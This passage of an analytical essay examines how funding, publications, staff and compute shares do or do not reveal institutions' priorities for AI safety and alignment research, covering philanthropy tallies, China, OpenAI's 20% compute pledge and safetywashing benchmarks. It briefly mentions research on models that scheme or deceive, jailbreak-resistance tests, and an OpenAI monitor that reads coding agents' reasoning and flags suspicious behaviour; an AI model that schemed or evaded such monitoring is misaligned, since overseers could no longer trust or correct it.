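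In October 2026, Weiss-Blatt put the total for AI existential-risk organisations at $2.879 billion. This figure mixes past grants, transfers and projections, so comparing it with the earlier one would not show that funding had nearly tripled. An auditor would first have to separate the three kinds of entry. Suppose a similar but smaller tally contains:

- $100 million that a donor gave to a grantmaking fund
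- $80 million that the fund passed on to research and campaign groups
- $10 million that one of those groups passed on to a university
- $50 million that the groups expect to receive next year

The tally comes to $240 million, but the donor has given only $100 million. The two transfers repeat $90 million of that donation, and the expected $50 million may never arrive. If the list left out the grantmaking fund's income, however, the fund's $80 million in grants would not be a repeat.

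The auditor then has to find out what the $100 million paid for. If $45 million went to research of any kind and $20 million of that to alignment, alignment research would be a twelfth of the original total. Weiss-Blatt's figure could also be much larger than the amount spent on alignment research, because the groups she documents include hundreds that campaign for strict regulation or a moratorium on advanced AI.

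A much larger total comes from the Bull Moose Project, which claimed, according to the New York Post, that a network of donors around Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) had already spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged another $37.8 billion. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes the Post's article and calls it deceptive. The article itself gives reason to doubt that most of the spending concerned AI, since it reports that political candidates, "dark money" groups and AI safety organisations received more than $611 million, about a tenth of the $5.9 billion. Coefficient Giving also funds other causes, such as global health, which probably explain much of the rest. The pledges are not evidence of current funding.

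ChinaTalk estimates that Western philanthropists give $250–600 million a year for AI safety. This range is wide, but an annual figure is more useful than a total covering an unstated mix of years. By this estimate, the whole Alignment Project is worth 6–14% of one year's safety philanthropy. ChinaTalk also predicts that giving will reach well over $1 billion by next year, once Anthropic and OpenAI are public companies and their shareholders can give more away. That prediction depends partly on share prices.

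Charitable money is also becoming harder to separate from company money. The news site TNW points out that founders' shares, employees' shares and corporate budgets all come from the same handful of AI companies. If an Anthropic employee donates company shares, an analyst could classify the donation as philanthropy because an individual gave it, or as industry funding because its value depends on Anthropic. The choice affects any claim about how much alignment research is independent of the companies it studies.

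Philanthropic funding is also a poor basis for measuring safety's share of AI research money. A donor that funds only AI safety devotes 100% of its AI research money to safety, however small its budget. For a donor with many causes, safety funding as a share of all its giving is more informative.

### China

China has very little independent funding for AI safety, according to ChinaTalk. The country has 539 billionaires, so the shortage isn't due to a lack of private wealth. ChinaTalk blames charity regulations. A 2016 law requires charities to register, disclose their finances and work under the leadership of the Communist Party. The government encourages donations to causes it already recognises as useful, and 62% of donations in 2023 went to health and education. Chinese charities received about $21 billion that year, compared with $557 billion in the United States.

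Foreign donors can't easily make up the difference. Another 2016 law requires foreign non-profits to register an office in China or work through an approved Chinese partner, and public-security authorities supervise them. One researcher found that, in the years after the law, many Chinese non-profits went from getting 80–90% of their funding from abroad to getting 80–90% from domestic sources.

Most safety research in China therefore takes place in state-backed institutions, including Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which also develop AI models. None of the largest institutions works mainly on safety. To calculate the government's safety spending, an outsider would need to know how much of its budget each institution spends on safety. Even China's counterpart to the British institute, launched in February 2025, is a network of people who already worked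 at other organisations and has no separate budget or staff.

Comparing budgets for dedicated safety bodies would put China close to zero, which would understate its research effort, given how many safety papers Shanghai AI Lab publishes. Independent funding still matters. ChinaTalk argues that it lets researchers spend years on ideas that neither the state nor a leading company considers important yet, as happened with much early work on AI safety in the West. A state-backed laboratory can publish many safety papers without giving its researchers that freedom.

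## What companies' and universities' own publications show

AI companies rarely publish research budgets by topic, so outsiders mostly use a company's papers and blog posts to judge how much safety research it does. Counting one company's publications is much like counting a whole field's, except that the company chooses what to publish.

### Companies and universities compared

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers had authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington). The researchers classed 1,178 of the papers (12.5%) as research on safety and reliability.

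Most of the papers came from searching OpenAlex for terms such as "language model" and "transformer", and the rest came from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. Filtering for safety-related keywords, some as general as "control" and "evaluation", removed roughly half of the collection. A language model then rejected about two-thirds of the remaining papers and put each of the others in one of eight categories: testing and evaluation, alignment, post-deployment risks, ethics and bias, safety of AI agents, interpretability, policy and governance, and privacy and security.

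This definition is very broad. The alignment category alone covers both research on deceptive models and work on making chatbots more helpful.

The paper's main table and its appendix give different totals:

| | Universities | Companies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers, counted in full | 795 | 383 | 1,178 |
| Other papers, counted in full | 6,104 | 2,157 | 8,261 |
| **Safety's share** | **11.5%** | **15.1%** | **12.5%** |
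| Safety papers, adjusted for authorship | 438 | 255 | 693 |
| Other papers, adjusted for authorship | 3,140 | 1,272 | 4,412 |
| **Safety's share** | **12.2%** | **16.7%** | **13.6%** |

The adjusted counts are smaller because they credit each institution only with its own authors' share of a paper. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half a paper. The total excludes the shares of authors outside the 11 institutions.

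The paper labels the "other papers" rows "All Generative AI", but the full counts add up to 9,439 only if those rows leave out the safety papers. Taking the label literally would give the companies a share of 17.8% instead of 15.1%.

Safety's share is higher at the companies by either method, but this doesn't show that all five companies give it more attention. Google DeepMind, counted together with the rest of Google in this study, wrote 969 of the companies' 1,527 author-adjusted papers. OpenAI wrote 64 and Anthropic 62, so the average is weak evidence about either.

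Unpublished research could also explain the gap. If the companies had published about 800 more papers on other generative AI subjects, or only about 30 more per company per year, their share would have fallen to the universities' 11.5%.

Company research concentrated on alignment and testing, while universities did nearly all the influential work on ethics and bias. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, where deployed systems could do serious harm. Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk for the companies' choices. Their categories can't separate these causes, because alignment includes both training chatbots to be more pleasant and studying whether models scheme.

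They also argue that companies have an outsized influence, because company papers received an average of 78 citations and university papers 22. But citation totals can depend heavily on a few papers. The data include only an early version of OpenAI's InstructGPT paper and omit the published version, which has about 13,000 citations. For comparison, the data record 17,709 citations for all of OpenAI's papers.

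### Counting the output of single companies

An earlier study shows how easily such counts miss relevant work. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney and Guest, 2024), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, covers papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The researchers looked for papers by searching a preprint server for keywords in titles and by following links on the companies' websites. They identified three neglected topics: model organisms, safety problems that arise when several AI systems interact, and systems designed to be safe from the start, for example with mathematical proofs about their behaviour.

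One reader familiar with Google DeepMind's interpretability research estimated that the dataset missed about half of it. Most of the missing papers he listed had no matching keyword in the title and no link on the company's website. The researchers acknowledged the limitation but didn't add the papers, because correcting the list for only one company would have made the comparison inconsistent. They also let each company decide what counted as a paper, so they included Anthropic's "Circuit Updates" because Anthropic's website described it as one. The comparison therefore partly depended on which work each company linked to on its website and how it described that work.

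*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) estimated how safety's share of each company's output changed over time. Finke used 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, going back to 2016, 86 from Anthropic's, going back to 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publication index, which starts in 2023. A Gemini model used only the titles to estimate the probability that each item was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke rounded the safety probability to yes or no, then fitted a line for each company, allowing its slope to change over time.

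Safety's share of publications rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from its work around 2023, but also suggested that the fall may have a more innocent explanation, with safety keeping its share of Anthropic's research while teams working on products such as Claude Code began to publish more.

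Finke warns against comparing the companies' levels directly, because a post on a company's main blog is a different kind of item from an entry in a paper index. A company selects a few pieces of work for its blog, and OpenAI seems more selective than Anthropic. An index includes many routine papers, so Finke thinks DeepMind's share better reflects how its researchers spend their time. The three companies' 90% confidence intervals also overlap or nearly overlap.

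Readers of Finke's post found further problems. Anthropic publishes many safety posts only on a separate alignment blog, which the program did not search. Suppose a company publishes ten safety posts and ten others a year, then moves six of the safety posts to a specialist site. Safety's share of posts on the main blog falls from 50% to 29%, even though the company's research hasn't changed. Another reader pointed out that DeepMind does a lot of scientific research unrelated to its chatbots and can publish it freely, which lowers safety's share of its papers.

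A list of safety papers compiled for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives a different picture. The institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies on their safety practices. The list covers research that could plausibly help to avert extreme risks from misaligned or misused AI, and leaves out model cards and papers on invented facts:

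| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The institute found no such papers from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral.

The institute's count of Anthropic's safety papers nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025, even though Finke found that safety's share of the company's blog fell. Both results can be correct if Anthropic's other posts increased faster or it moved safety posts elsewhere. At DeepMind, the number of safety papers fell while safety's share rose slightly. The institute's count is the better guide to whether a company is doing more safety research, but it has no denominator, so it can't show whether safety's share of the company's research is growing.

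### Who writes the safety papers now

A growing share of conference research on AI safety comes from outside the organisations known for it, according to the AI Safety Research Tracker's search for affiliations and funders. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers (56%) had a verified link to a safety organisation, company or funder on the Tracker's list, compared with 150 of 954 (16%) in 2026. The share fell because papers without such a link increased from 4 to 804.

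Most of the growth has therefore come from researchers with no visible connection to the established safety field, even though the number of papers linked to that field's organisations rose thirtyfold. The Tracker's team estimates that it missed about 10% of affiliations, but adding those would raise the organisations' 2026 share to only about 17%.

Some of the unlinked authors may be alignment specialists whose university groups are missing from the list. Others may be mainstream researchers who now study attacks on chatbots or ways to train them.

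The Tracker's ranking of organisations depends on how it assigns credit. When each paper is credited to one main organisation, the leaders are MATS, a training programme for safety researchers (48 papers), the Montreal research institute Mila (46) and Google DeepMind (42). But a company is credited only if its own authors led the work, whereas a fellowship programme can be credited for a mention in the acknowledgements. The Tracker's team also says its classifier was deliberately lenient towards organisations that are not companies.

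Google DeepMind has 107 papers with at least one affiliated author, OpenAI has 74 and Anthropic has 51. Anthropic is last of the three by this measure but first in the Future of Life Institute's list. The Tracker's count includes papers on which company researchers only helped with or supervised someone else's project.

### What publications leave out

Companies have commercial reasons to keep methods for improving their best models secret, and fewer reasons to hide most safety findings, so they do not publish all kinds of research equally. Suppose a company completes 10 safety projects and 90 others, and publishes 8 of the safety projects and 20 of the others. Safety makes up 10% of its projects but 29% of its publications. If the company becomes more secretive and publishes only 10 of the others, safety's share of publications rises to 44% without any additional safety work.

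This kind of secrecy may be increasing. Strauss and colleagues found that several institutions published less on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest drop at Google DeepMind. They cite reporting that the company was holding back research for competitive reasons. Safety research can also go unpublished. Finke had heard from safety researchers at DeepMind who found it harder than their peers elsewhere to get resources or permission to publish.

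Safety work inside product teams may never become a paper. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their dataset, although these are routine parts of running a chatbot. The Future of Life Institute credits Z.ai, a Chinese developer, with building some safety research into its products, but lists no papers from the company. The institute also describes a system at OpenAI in which one model reads the full working of the company's internal coding agents and reports suspicious behaviour. Running such a system could take more staff and computing power than producing several papers, but a publication count would include at most one paper or post about it.

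Publishing safety research also helps a company's reputation. The Future of Life Institute uses the number of safety papers as one of the indicators behind its company grades, which gives companies a small extra reason to publish. When the institute asked companies whether they had a plan for keeping very advanced AI controllable, OpenAI mentioned a blog for alignment work in progress that it had launched in December. More posts from OpenAI in 2026 could therefore reflect this new outlet rather than more research. Other scientists can still check and use research that was published partly for publicity.

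### Staff

Counting the people who work on safety would avoid some of these problems, because a company has to pay them whether or not they publish. But the count depends on how the company assigns people to teams. In July 2023, OpenAI created a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. The team had about 25 members left when OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research division so that they would not work in isolation.

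A count by team name would show a fall from about 25 people to none, even if they all continued the same work. It would have shown no change if OpenAI had kept the team but given its members other projects.

Departures are clearer evidence of lost capacity. In August 2024, Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left, including the cofounder John Schulman. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, said resignations had decimated OpenAI's group working on the safety of future highly capable AI. To estimate the share of OpenAI's staff working on safety, an analyst would also need to know how many people the company had hired for the same work and how fast the rest of it was growing.

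### OpenAI's 20% pledge

When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to alignment research over the next four years. Companies rarely state such a share in advance, so it should have been possible to check whether OpenAI kept the pledge.

For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) interviewed about six people familiar with the team's work, who all said the team never received close to 20%. It got a much smaller amount in the company's quarterly budgets, and managers routinely turned down its requests for more. The sources were anonymous, but Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

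One source told Kahn that nobody had defined how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or very little until the last year. The choice matters a lot because OpenAI's computing power grew so fast. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates it in units of Nvidia's H100 chip. Using its 2023 estimate as the base for the pledge gives these shares of OpenAI's total:

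| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated total, in H100 equivalents | 103,000 | 386,000 | 1,700,000 |
| Share needed if the pledge means 20% a year | 20% | 5.3% | 1.2% |
| Share needed if it means 5% a year | 5% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

These figures are rough, partly because the computing power "secured" by July 2023 may have included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. They still show that OpenAI could keep its promise in 2025 with about 1% of its computing power or less. About half of the 2025 total went to serving customers, so the promised amount would be roughly 2% or less of the computing power used for research.

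Even under the most generous reading, 20% would have been a lot of computing power for a team of 25, at about 20,600 H100 equivalents, or more than 800 per person. Safety's share of OpenAI's staff could therefore have been very different from its share of the company's computing power.

In a 2024 letter to US senators, OpenAI said that its commitment of computing power had always been for safety work across the company, not for one team, and that it continued to uphold it. OpenAI's original announcement partly supports this, because it described many teams as contributing. But the announcement also described the computing power as being for aligning superintelligent systems, a much narrower purpose than "AI safety". Under the broader description, OpenAI could count tests of its current chatbots toward the commitment.

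The reporting is good evidence that OpenAI did not give the Superalignment team the promised resources in its first year. It does not show whether the company as a whole will meet the four-year pledge, which runs until July 2027.

No leading AI company appears to have published safety's share of its staff or computing power in 2025 or 2026. They have disclosed totals or sums of money instead. OpenAI has revealed the total power capacity of its data centres, which Epoch AI used to estimate its computing power. OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute that its non-profit foundation plans to invest at least $1 billion within a year, with "AI resilience" as one focus, but this is charitable spending outside the company's own research. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* collects data on staff, computing power and job advertisements. An analyst could use the advertisements to estimate how much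 of a company's hiring is for safety, but not how existing employees spend their time. Outsiders could check the 20% pledge in 2027 only if OpenAI said how much computing power it had used for alignment and which projects it had counted.

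## When a share is evidence of a priority

Suppose a count finds that 2% of an institution's AI research concerns alignment. Readers often conclude that the institution gives alignment a low priority, but this follows only with several further premises:

1. The items labelled "alignment" are about alignment, and the other items are not.
2. Nobody adopted the label mainly to attract money or approval.
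3. The items counted cover the research that the institution does or pays for.
4. Each item stands for a similar amount of effort.
5. The institution chose this allocation and could have chosen another.
6. 2% is low by some relevant standard.

Treating a 20% share as proof of a high priority requires the same premises, with "high" in the last one. If any of them is false, the conclusion may still be true, but the share is poor evidence for it.

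### Labels and what the work measures

People use "alignment" for several aims, but an analyst can deal with much of the ambiguity by applying one definition to every document. Researchers who sincerely aim at safety can still test something else, and Jha and colleagues recommend that they distinguish the ideal of alignment from the stand-in that an experiment actually measures.

The stand-in is usually a benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI models. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined whether common safety benchmarks measure anything besides general ability. They use "safetywashing" for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. For language models, their method had three steps:

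1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics and medical questions.
2. They combined these into one capability score per model, using the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination captured about 71% of the variation.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings matched.

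A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite. Higher scores always mean safer models.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
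| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| GCG | Resists computer-generated jailbreaks | −0.28 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The tests of general ability had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. By that standard, MT-Bench, which researchers use to measure alignment with human preferences, is practically another capability test. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely.

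How a test is scored can matter as much as its subject. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, correlated at 0.96 with accuracy on a general-knowledge test, because it also rewards correct answers. Another measure, which isolates the error in confidence, correlated with accuracy at only 0.20.

These results don't show that half of safety research is mislabelled, because the study tested benchmarks rather than papers, and some benchmarks appear in far more papers than others. The study also left out research on transparency, which has no well-established benchmarks, so it mostly didn't test interpretability, the largest topic in the conference counts.

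A team can also use a capability-related benchmark properly. If it trains the same model in two ways and one version repeats fewer falsehoods, differences in model size cannot explain the result. Ren and colleagues accept that holding the model constant would help, but reply that researchers have often dropped such precautions once a benchmark became popular. They also report that Google DeepMind and other developers have presented results on one version of a bias test as evidence of safety, although scores on that version mostly follow capability.

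Later discussion has weakened some of the statistics and strengthened the general worry. A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum post about the study, argued that the slope matters more than the correlation, because a company can't advertise much progress if the best model scores only one point higher than the worst, even if the rankings match perfectly. A co-author of the study replied that they had used correlations mainly to have one standard measure for every benchmark.

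Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. On one benchmark, the correlation with general knowledge was 0.71 by one scoring method and 0.16 by another, and the 0.16 had been 0.85 when they had tested only nine models. An apparent trade-off between two of the safety benchmarks also disappeared when they increased the number of models from seven to 18. Ren and colleagues had a larger sample and some very high correlations, so their main finding is less fragile, but a moderate correlation among a couple of dozen models is weak evidence.

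Wang and colleagues also found that a program that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.69 on a test of spotting unsafe behaviour, higher than five of the 21 real models.

A benchmark can be independent of capability and still be a poor measure of safety. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only risks that the designers had defined in advance, and 79% relied mainly on pass-or-fail rates, which ignore how serious a failure is. The paper points out that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm. In interviews for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), benchmark developers were often unsure whether anyone used their safety benchmarks as intended, or at all.

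### Relabelling

Researchers can change a label without changing the work. Ren and colleagues describe three ways this happens. Work by a well-known safety team counts as safety research by default, companies report flattering safety scores for public relations, and applicants describe capability research as safety research to please a funder. All three are plausible, but Ren and colleagues don't estimate how common they are.

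If existing work is often relabelled as alignment, a funder can double alignment's share of its portfolio without paying for any more alignment research. Suppose a funder announces a new alignment programme and its alignment grants rise from 20 to 40. An analyst could check what each of the 20 new grantees was doing before the announcement. If 12 have kept the same methods, data and research questions, only eight of the new grants are good evidence of a change in research.

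An increase that comes from relabelling is still some evidence of the funder's stated priority, because applicants would not relabel their work unless they thought the funder wanted alignment research. Relabelling can also lower the measured share, as when a team calls its alignment work "reliability" because the old label has become unpopular with a new government.

### Missing research and unequal costs

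Most counts miss part of what an institution does, and the missing research may well differ from the rest. An analyst can still limit the error. Suppose a count covers 60% of a research budget and finds an alignment share of 2%. If the missing 40% contains no alignment research, the true share is 1.2%. If a tenth of the missing research concerns alignment, it is 5.2%:

0.60 × 2% + 0.40 × 10% = 5.2%

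If alignment makes up no more than a tenth of the missing research, the true share lies between 1.2% and 5.2%. That range may be enough to reject a company's claim that it spends a fifth of its budget on alignment, but it is too wide to rank the company against a competitor whose share is 3%.

Differences in cost between projects are harder to deal with. Suppose a laboratory runs 50 theoretical alignment projects at €200,000 each and 50 projects that train large models at €20 million each. Alignment accounts for half of the projects but only about 1% of the spending.

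Counting money is usually better than counting projects, but a small share of spending doesn't necessarily mean a low priority. A laboratory that spends 1% of its budget on alignment might be funding every good alignment idea its staff have. The 1% would then reflect how cheap theory is, much as a university can value mathematics highly and still spend more on physics laboratories. An outsider would learn more from what the laboratory turns down. If it rejects promising €200,000 alignment projects while approving mediocre €20 million training runs, cost no longer explains the low share.

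The right unit also depends on what is scarce, because a company gives up more by allocating a resource it is short of, such as chips or experienced researchers.

### Who chose the allocation

A share reveals a priority only if somebody chose that share. Nobody chose the 2% that ETO reports for published AI research as a whole. It is the combined result of decisions by thousands of researchers, employers, reviewers and funders, so it can't be the priority of any one of them.

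A university is a similar case on a smaller scale, because its academics mostly choose their own topics. Its share of alignment papers may reflect whom it happened to hire ten years ago. The university's own decisions are easier to see in new professorships, buildings and internal grants.

Funders have more control, but they depend on applicants. A funder might set aside €50 million for alignment and receive only €8 million worth of good proposals. Its portfolio would then suggest a much lower priority than its budget did. The number of good applications it rejected helps to distinguish a shortage of applicants from a lack of interest by the funder. The UK's Alignment Project funded fewer than one application in ten, so it clearly had no shortage of applicants, but this doesn't show how many of the rejected proposals were good enough to fund.

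A shortage of applicants is a weaker excuse for a low share the longer it lasts, because a funder can pay for doctoral places, fellowships and small exploratory grants, all of which produce applicants later. If a funder has complained about a shortage for ten years and funded none of these, its low share is better evidence of a low priority.

A funder may also spend little on alignment because it expects others to fund it. A science ministry could believe that AI companies will pay for alignment research because they need controllable products, and spend its own money on subjects with no commercial sponsor. It could then give alignment a low share and still think it very important. But the ministry could be wrong, and the companies might be expecting governments to pay. An analyst should check whether the ministry has looked at what others fund, and should add up spending from all funders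 before concluding that society neglects alignment.

### Average and marginal priority

A funder's budget contains old decisions as well as new ones. Suppose a large funder raises its AI research budget from $980 million to $1,000 million and its alignment funding from $10 million to $20 million. Alignment's average share is its share of the whole budget, and its marginal share is its share of the increase:

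- average share = 20 ÷ 1,000 = 2%
- marginal share = (20 − 10) ÷ (1,000 − 980) = 50%

Half of the funder's new money went to alignment, but 98% of its total spending goes to other things, so the funder and a critic can each cite an accurate figure.

A small funder that gives 10% of its $100 million budget to alignment has an average share five times as high as the large funder's, but the large funder pays for twice as much alignment research. The small funder's marginal share can't be calculated without last year's budget. If it gave alignment $15 million last year, it has cut that funding by a third, even though 10% is a high share.

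Of these figures, the average share best describes a whole portfolio, while the marginal share is better for spotting a change of direction. The amount of money matters most to the researchers who need funding.

However, the marginal share can exaggerate a priority. If the large funder's total had risen by only $5 million, the same increase for alignment would have given a marginal share of 200%. The calculation also treats the old $980 million as fixed, though some grants end every year and the funder has to decide what to do with that money. Suppose the funder had already promised $800 million of this year's budget to running projects, including $10 million for alignment. Of the remaining $200 million, it gave $10 million, or 5%, to alignment. This figure is usually the best measure of what the funder currently wants, but calculating it requires the start and end dates of every grant.

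The ten conferences covered by *Whose Safety?* accepted 5,647 more papers in 2025 than in 2024. Safety papers accounted for 702 of that increase, or 12%, but only 6.4% of all papers accepted in 2025. No institution chose these numbers, so the 12% shows where the field is moving, not anyone's priorities.

### "Too little" compared with what?

Even if every other premise holds, a count measures only how much alignment research an institution supports. A critic who calls that amount too little has to say how much would be enough.

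Health researchers have worked on this problem for decades. They compare funding for each disease with its burden, often measured in disability-adjusted life years. This unit adds years of life lost to early death and years lived with illness, with the latter weighted by severity. In a 1999 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Gross, Anderson and Powe compared US National Institutes of Health funding for 29 conditions with several measures of burden. Funding had no clear relation to the number of cases, a weak relation to deaths, and a stronger one to disability-adjusted life years. AIDS and breast cancer received relatively generous funding whichever measure the study used to predict funding, but for some other diseases, whether funding looked generous depended on the measure.

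Comparing funding with disease burden is useful because people have to name a standard to do it, and a large mismatch calls for an explanation from the funder. It does not show that funding should be proportional to burden. Scientists may have few promising ideas for treating a very harmful disease, and a disease that does little harm now may be under control because treatment works, or may be about to spread. The risk of spread could have made the generous funding for AIDS sensible.

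Alignment is a harder case. Its advocates are mainly worried about harm that hasn't happened yet, so there is no equivalent of a death count. An analyst would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, how bad it would be, and how far additional research would reduce that chance. Experts disagree widely about the chance of a catastrophe, and the effect of research on it may be even less certain.

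*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) is unusually explicit about its standard. It models a benevolent planner who weighs faster economic growth against the risk of human extinction. In the baseline, where AI raises growth to 30% a year and the planner discounts the future at 3% a year, the planner should accept the technology only if the one-off extinction risk is below 0.28%. The paper also finds that society should give up a very large part of its consumption to avoid the danger. It compares this with the small share of AI publications on safety and the tiny amount of safety spending, and calls the underinvestment "colossal".

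The argument is strong if readers accept the risk estimates and the planner's values, but its calculation of what society should pay compares a risky future with one in which payment makes a good outcome certain, which research can't guarantee. A person might pay half their savings for a sure cure and very little for a drug that probably won't work. Showing that alignment research deserves more money would require an estimate of how much risk the next billion dollars would remove, and the share of papers doesn't help produce that estimate.

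Another possible standard comes from computer security. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains, Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, a firm should spend at most about 37% of an expected loss on preventing it, and often much less. The reason is that the last weaknesses cost the most to remove.

This ceiling depends on the expected loss, not on the research budget. If the expected loss is €100 million, the ceiling is €37 million, which is 74% of one institution's €50 million research budget but only 0.74% of another's €5 billion budget. For a risk of human extinction, the expected loss may be so large that the ceiling doesn't limit spending in practice.

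### The proposal to spend at least a third

The best-known standard for AI safety funding is a fixed share. Bengio and colleagues propose that companies and public funders spend at least one-third of their AI research budgets on safety, both because of the stakes and because safety funding should be "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities".

The proposal to spend at least a third of a budget on safety is not based on an estimate of risk or of what the money would achieve. A third also does not necessarily make safety and capabilities funding comparable. If safety got a third and capabilities got the rest, capabilities would get twice as much. The two would be equal only if another third went to something else, such as applying existing systems. The resemblance to Gordon and Loeb's 37% is a coincidence, because their figure is a maximum share of an expected loss and the proposal is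 a minimum share of a budget.

The case for a large increase is stronger than the case for that particular number. Bengio and colleagues argue that many safety problems have received comparatively little work, so more research may bring progress. They also argue that these problems are unlikely to disappear as models become more capable, and that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early. If they are right, a government shouldn't wait for a precise calculation before spending more.

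A fixed share also has practical advantages. The amount rises automatically with the budget, and outsiders can understand the rule. If every leading company had to meet the same minimum, none would fall behind its competitors by meeting it.

The main objection is that spending is a poor substitute for safety. Suppose a company spends $3 billion a year on AI research, of which $150 million, or 5%, goes to safety. To raise that share to a third, it would have to move another $850 million to safety. It may not be able to hire enough good researchers for that, at least in the first few years. It could much more easily reclassify $850 million of work on making chatbots follow instructions, and defend the new label with safety benchmarks on which scores rise with general capability. A rule meant to increase safety research could then mostly change how companies label their existing work.

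Safety research may also need a different mix of resources from capabilities research. Bengio and colleagues write that developers can't solve these problems simply by training bigger models with more computing power. If safety depends more on people and new ideas, an institution could consider it equally important without spending as much on it.

A single required share also suits some institutions better than others. A company building the most capable systems creates more of the risk than a public fund that supports crop disease detection with small image classifiers. Requiring a third from both would probably be too little for the company or too much for the fund.

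Gan has modelled some effects of fixed shares on an AI laboratory's use of computing power over an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top human experts. In the cases tested, committing to a constant safety share before anyone knows how well safety research works has little downside, unless that research also makes AI more capable. This gives some support to the simple rule of fixing a share, but much real safety research may make AI more capable.

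A minimum share does not specify where the extra computing power comes from. In the model, it can come from customers, which does not delay new capabilities, or from capability research, which gives safety researchers more time but postpones better models. When it comes from customers, Gan finds that the laboratory should devote relatively more computing power to safety early on, because knowledge gained early reduces more of the later risk. In the baseline, doing so lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk starts lower. These figures depend on judgements about risk and on one scenario, so they can help compare rules but don't establish the right share.

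An alternative is to regulate results. Bengio and colleagues also propose that developers of the most advanced AI should have to show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits. Making a company spend a third on safety would be wasteful if it could show this while spending 10%, and would give false reassurance if it couldn't show it while spending half. But nobody yet has reliable methods for showing it, and the research needed to develop them costs money. A minimum share is therefore more defensible as a temporary rule for the leading companies than as a measure of how much safety research the world needs.

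### "A drop in the bucket" or "the dominant framing"

In two of the main counts, researchers found similar growth but described it in opposite ways. ETO reported that AI safety research grew by 312%, or roughly fourfold, between 2018 and 2023, and called it "still a drop in the bucket". Silva and Oduro found an almost fivefold increase between 2020 and 2023, and a much steeper rise by 2025, and called AI safety "the dominant framing" for assessing AI.

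The disagreement is partly about which research to count. ETO compares safety with all AI research, most of which has nothing to do with risk. Silva and Oduro focus on how it compares with AI ethics, which safety had narrowly overtaken at the conferences by 2025. A subject can be a small share of all AI research but the largest share of research on AI's dangers.

ETO's safety category includes much of the work on fairness and bias that Silva and Oduro classify as ethics. Under ETO's definition, growth in fairness research would count as growth in safety research, so the competition between safety and ethics would largely be missing from the figures.

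ETO's phrase describes a share of articles, while Silva and Oduro argue for dominance mainly from institutional evidence, such as AI companies' safety frameworks. Most of these frameworks have thresholds for loss of control but none for discrimination. Particular companies chose these thresholds, so the thresholds are better evidence of those companies' priorities than any number of conference papers. But they show only how a company ranks risks, and a company can rank loss of control above discrimination while spending very little on either.

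The two claims differ most in their standard of comparison. "A drop in the bucket" suggests that safety research is small compared with the effort to build AI, while "dominant" suggests that it is large compared with other fields competing for attention. Doubling research on both safety and ethics would partly answer the first complaint but not the second, and moving money from safety to ethics would do the reverse. A funder that had to reject half of a set of equally good applications from both fields could provide a better test of the claim about dominance by publishing which ones it rejected.
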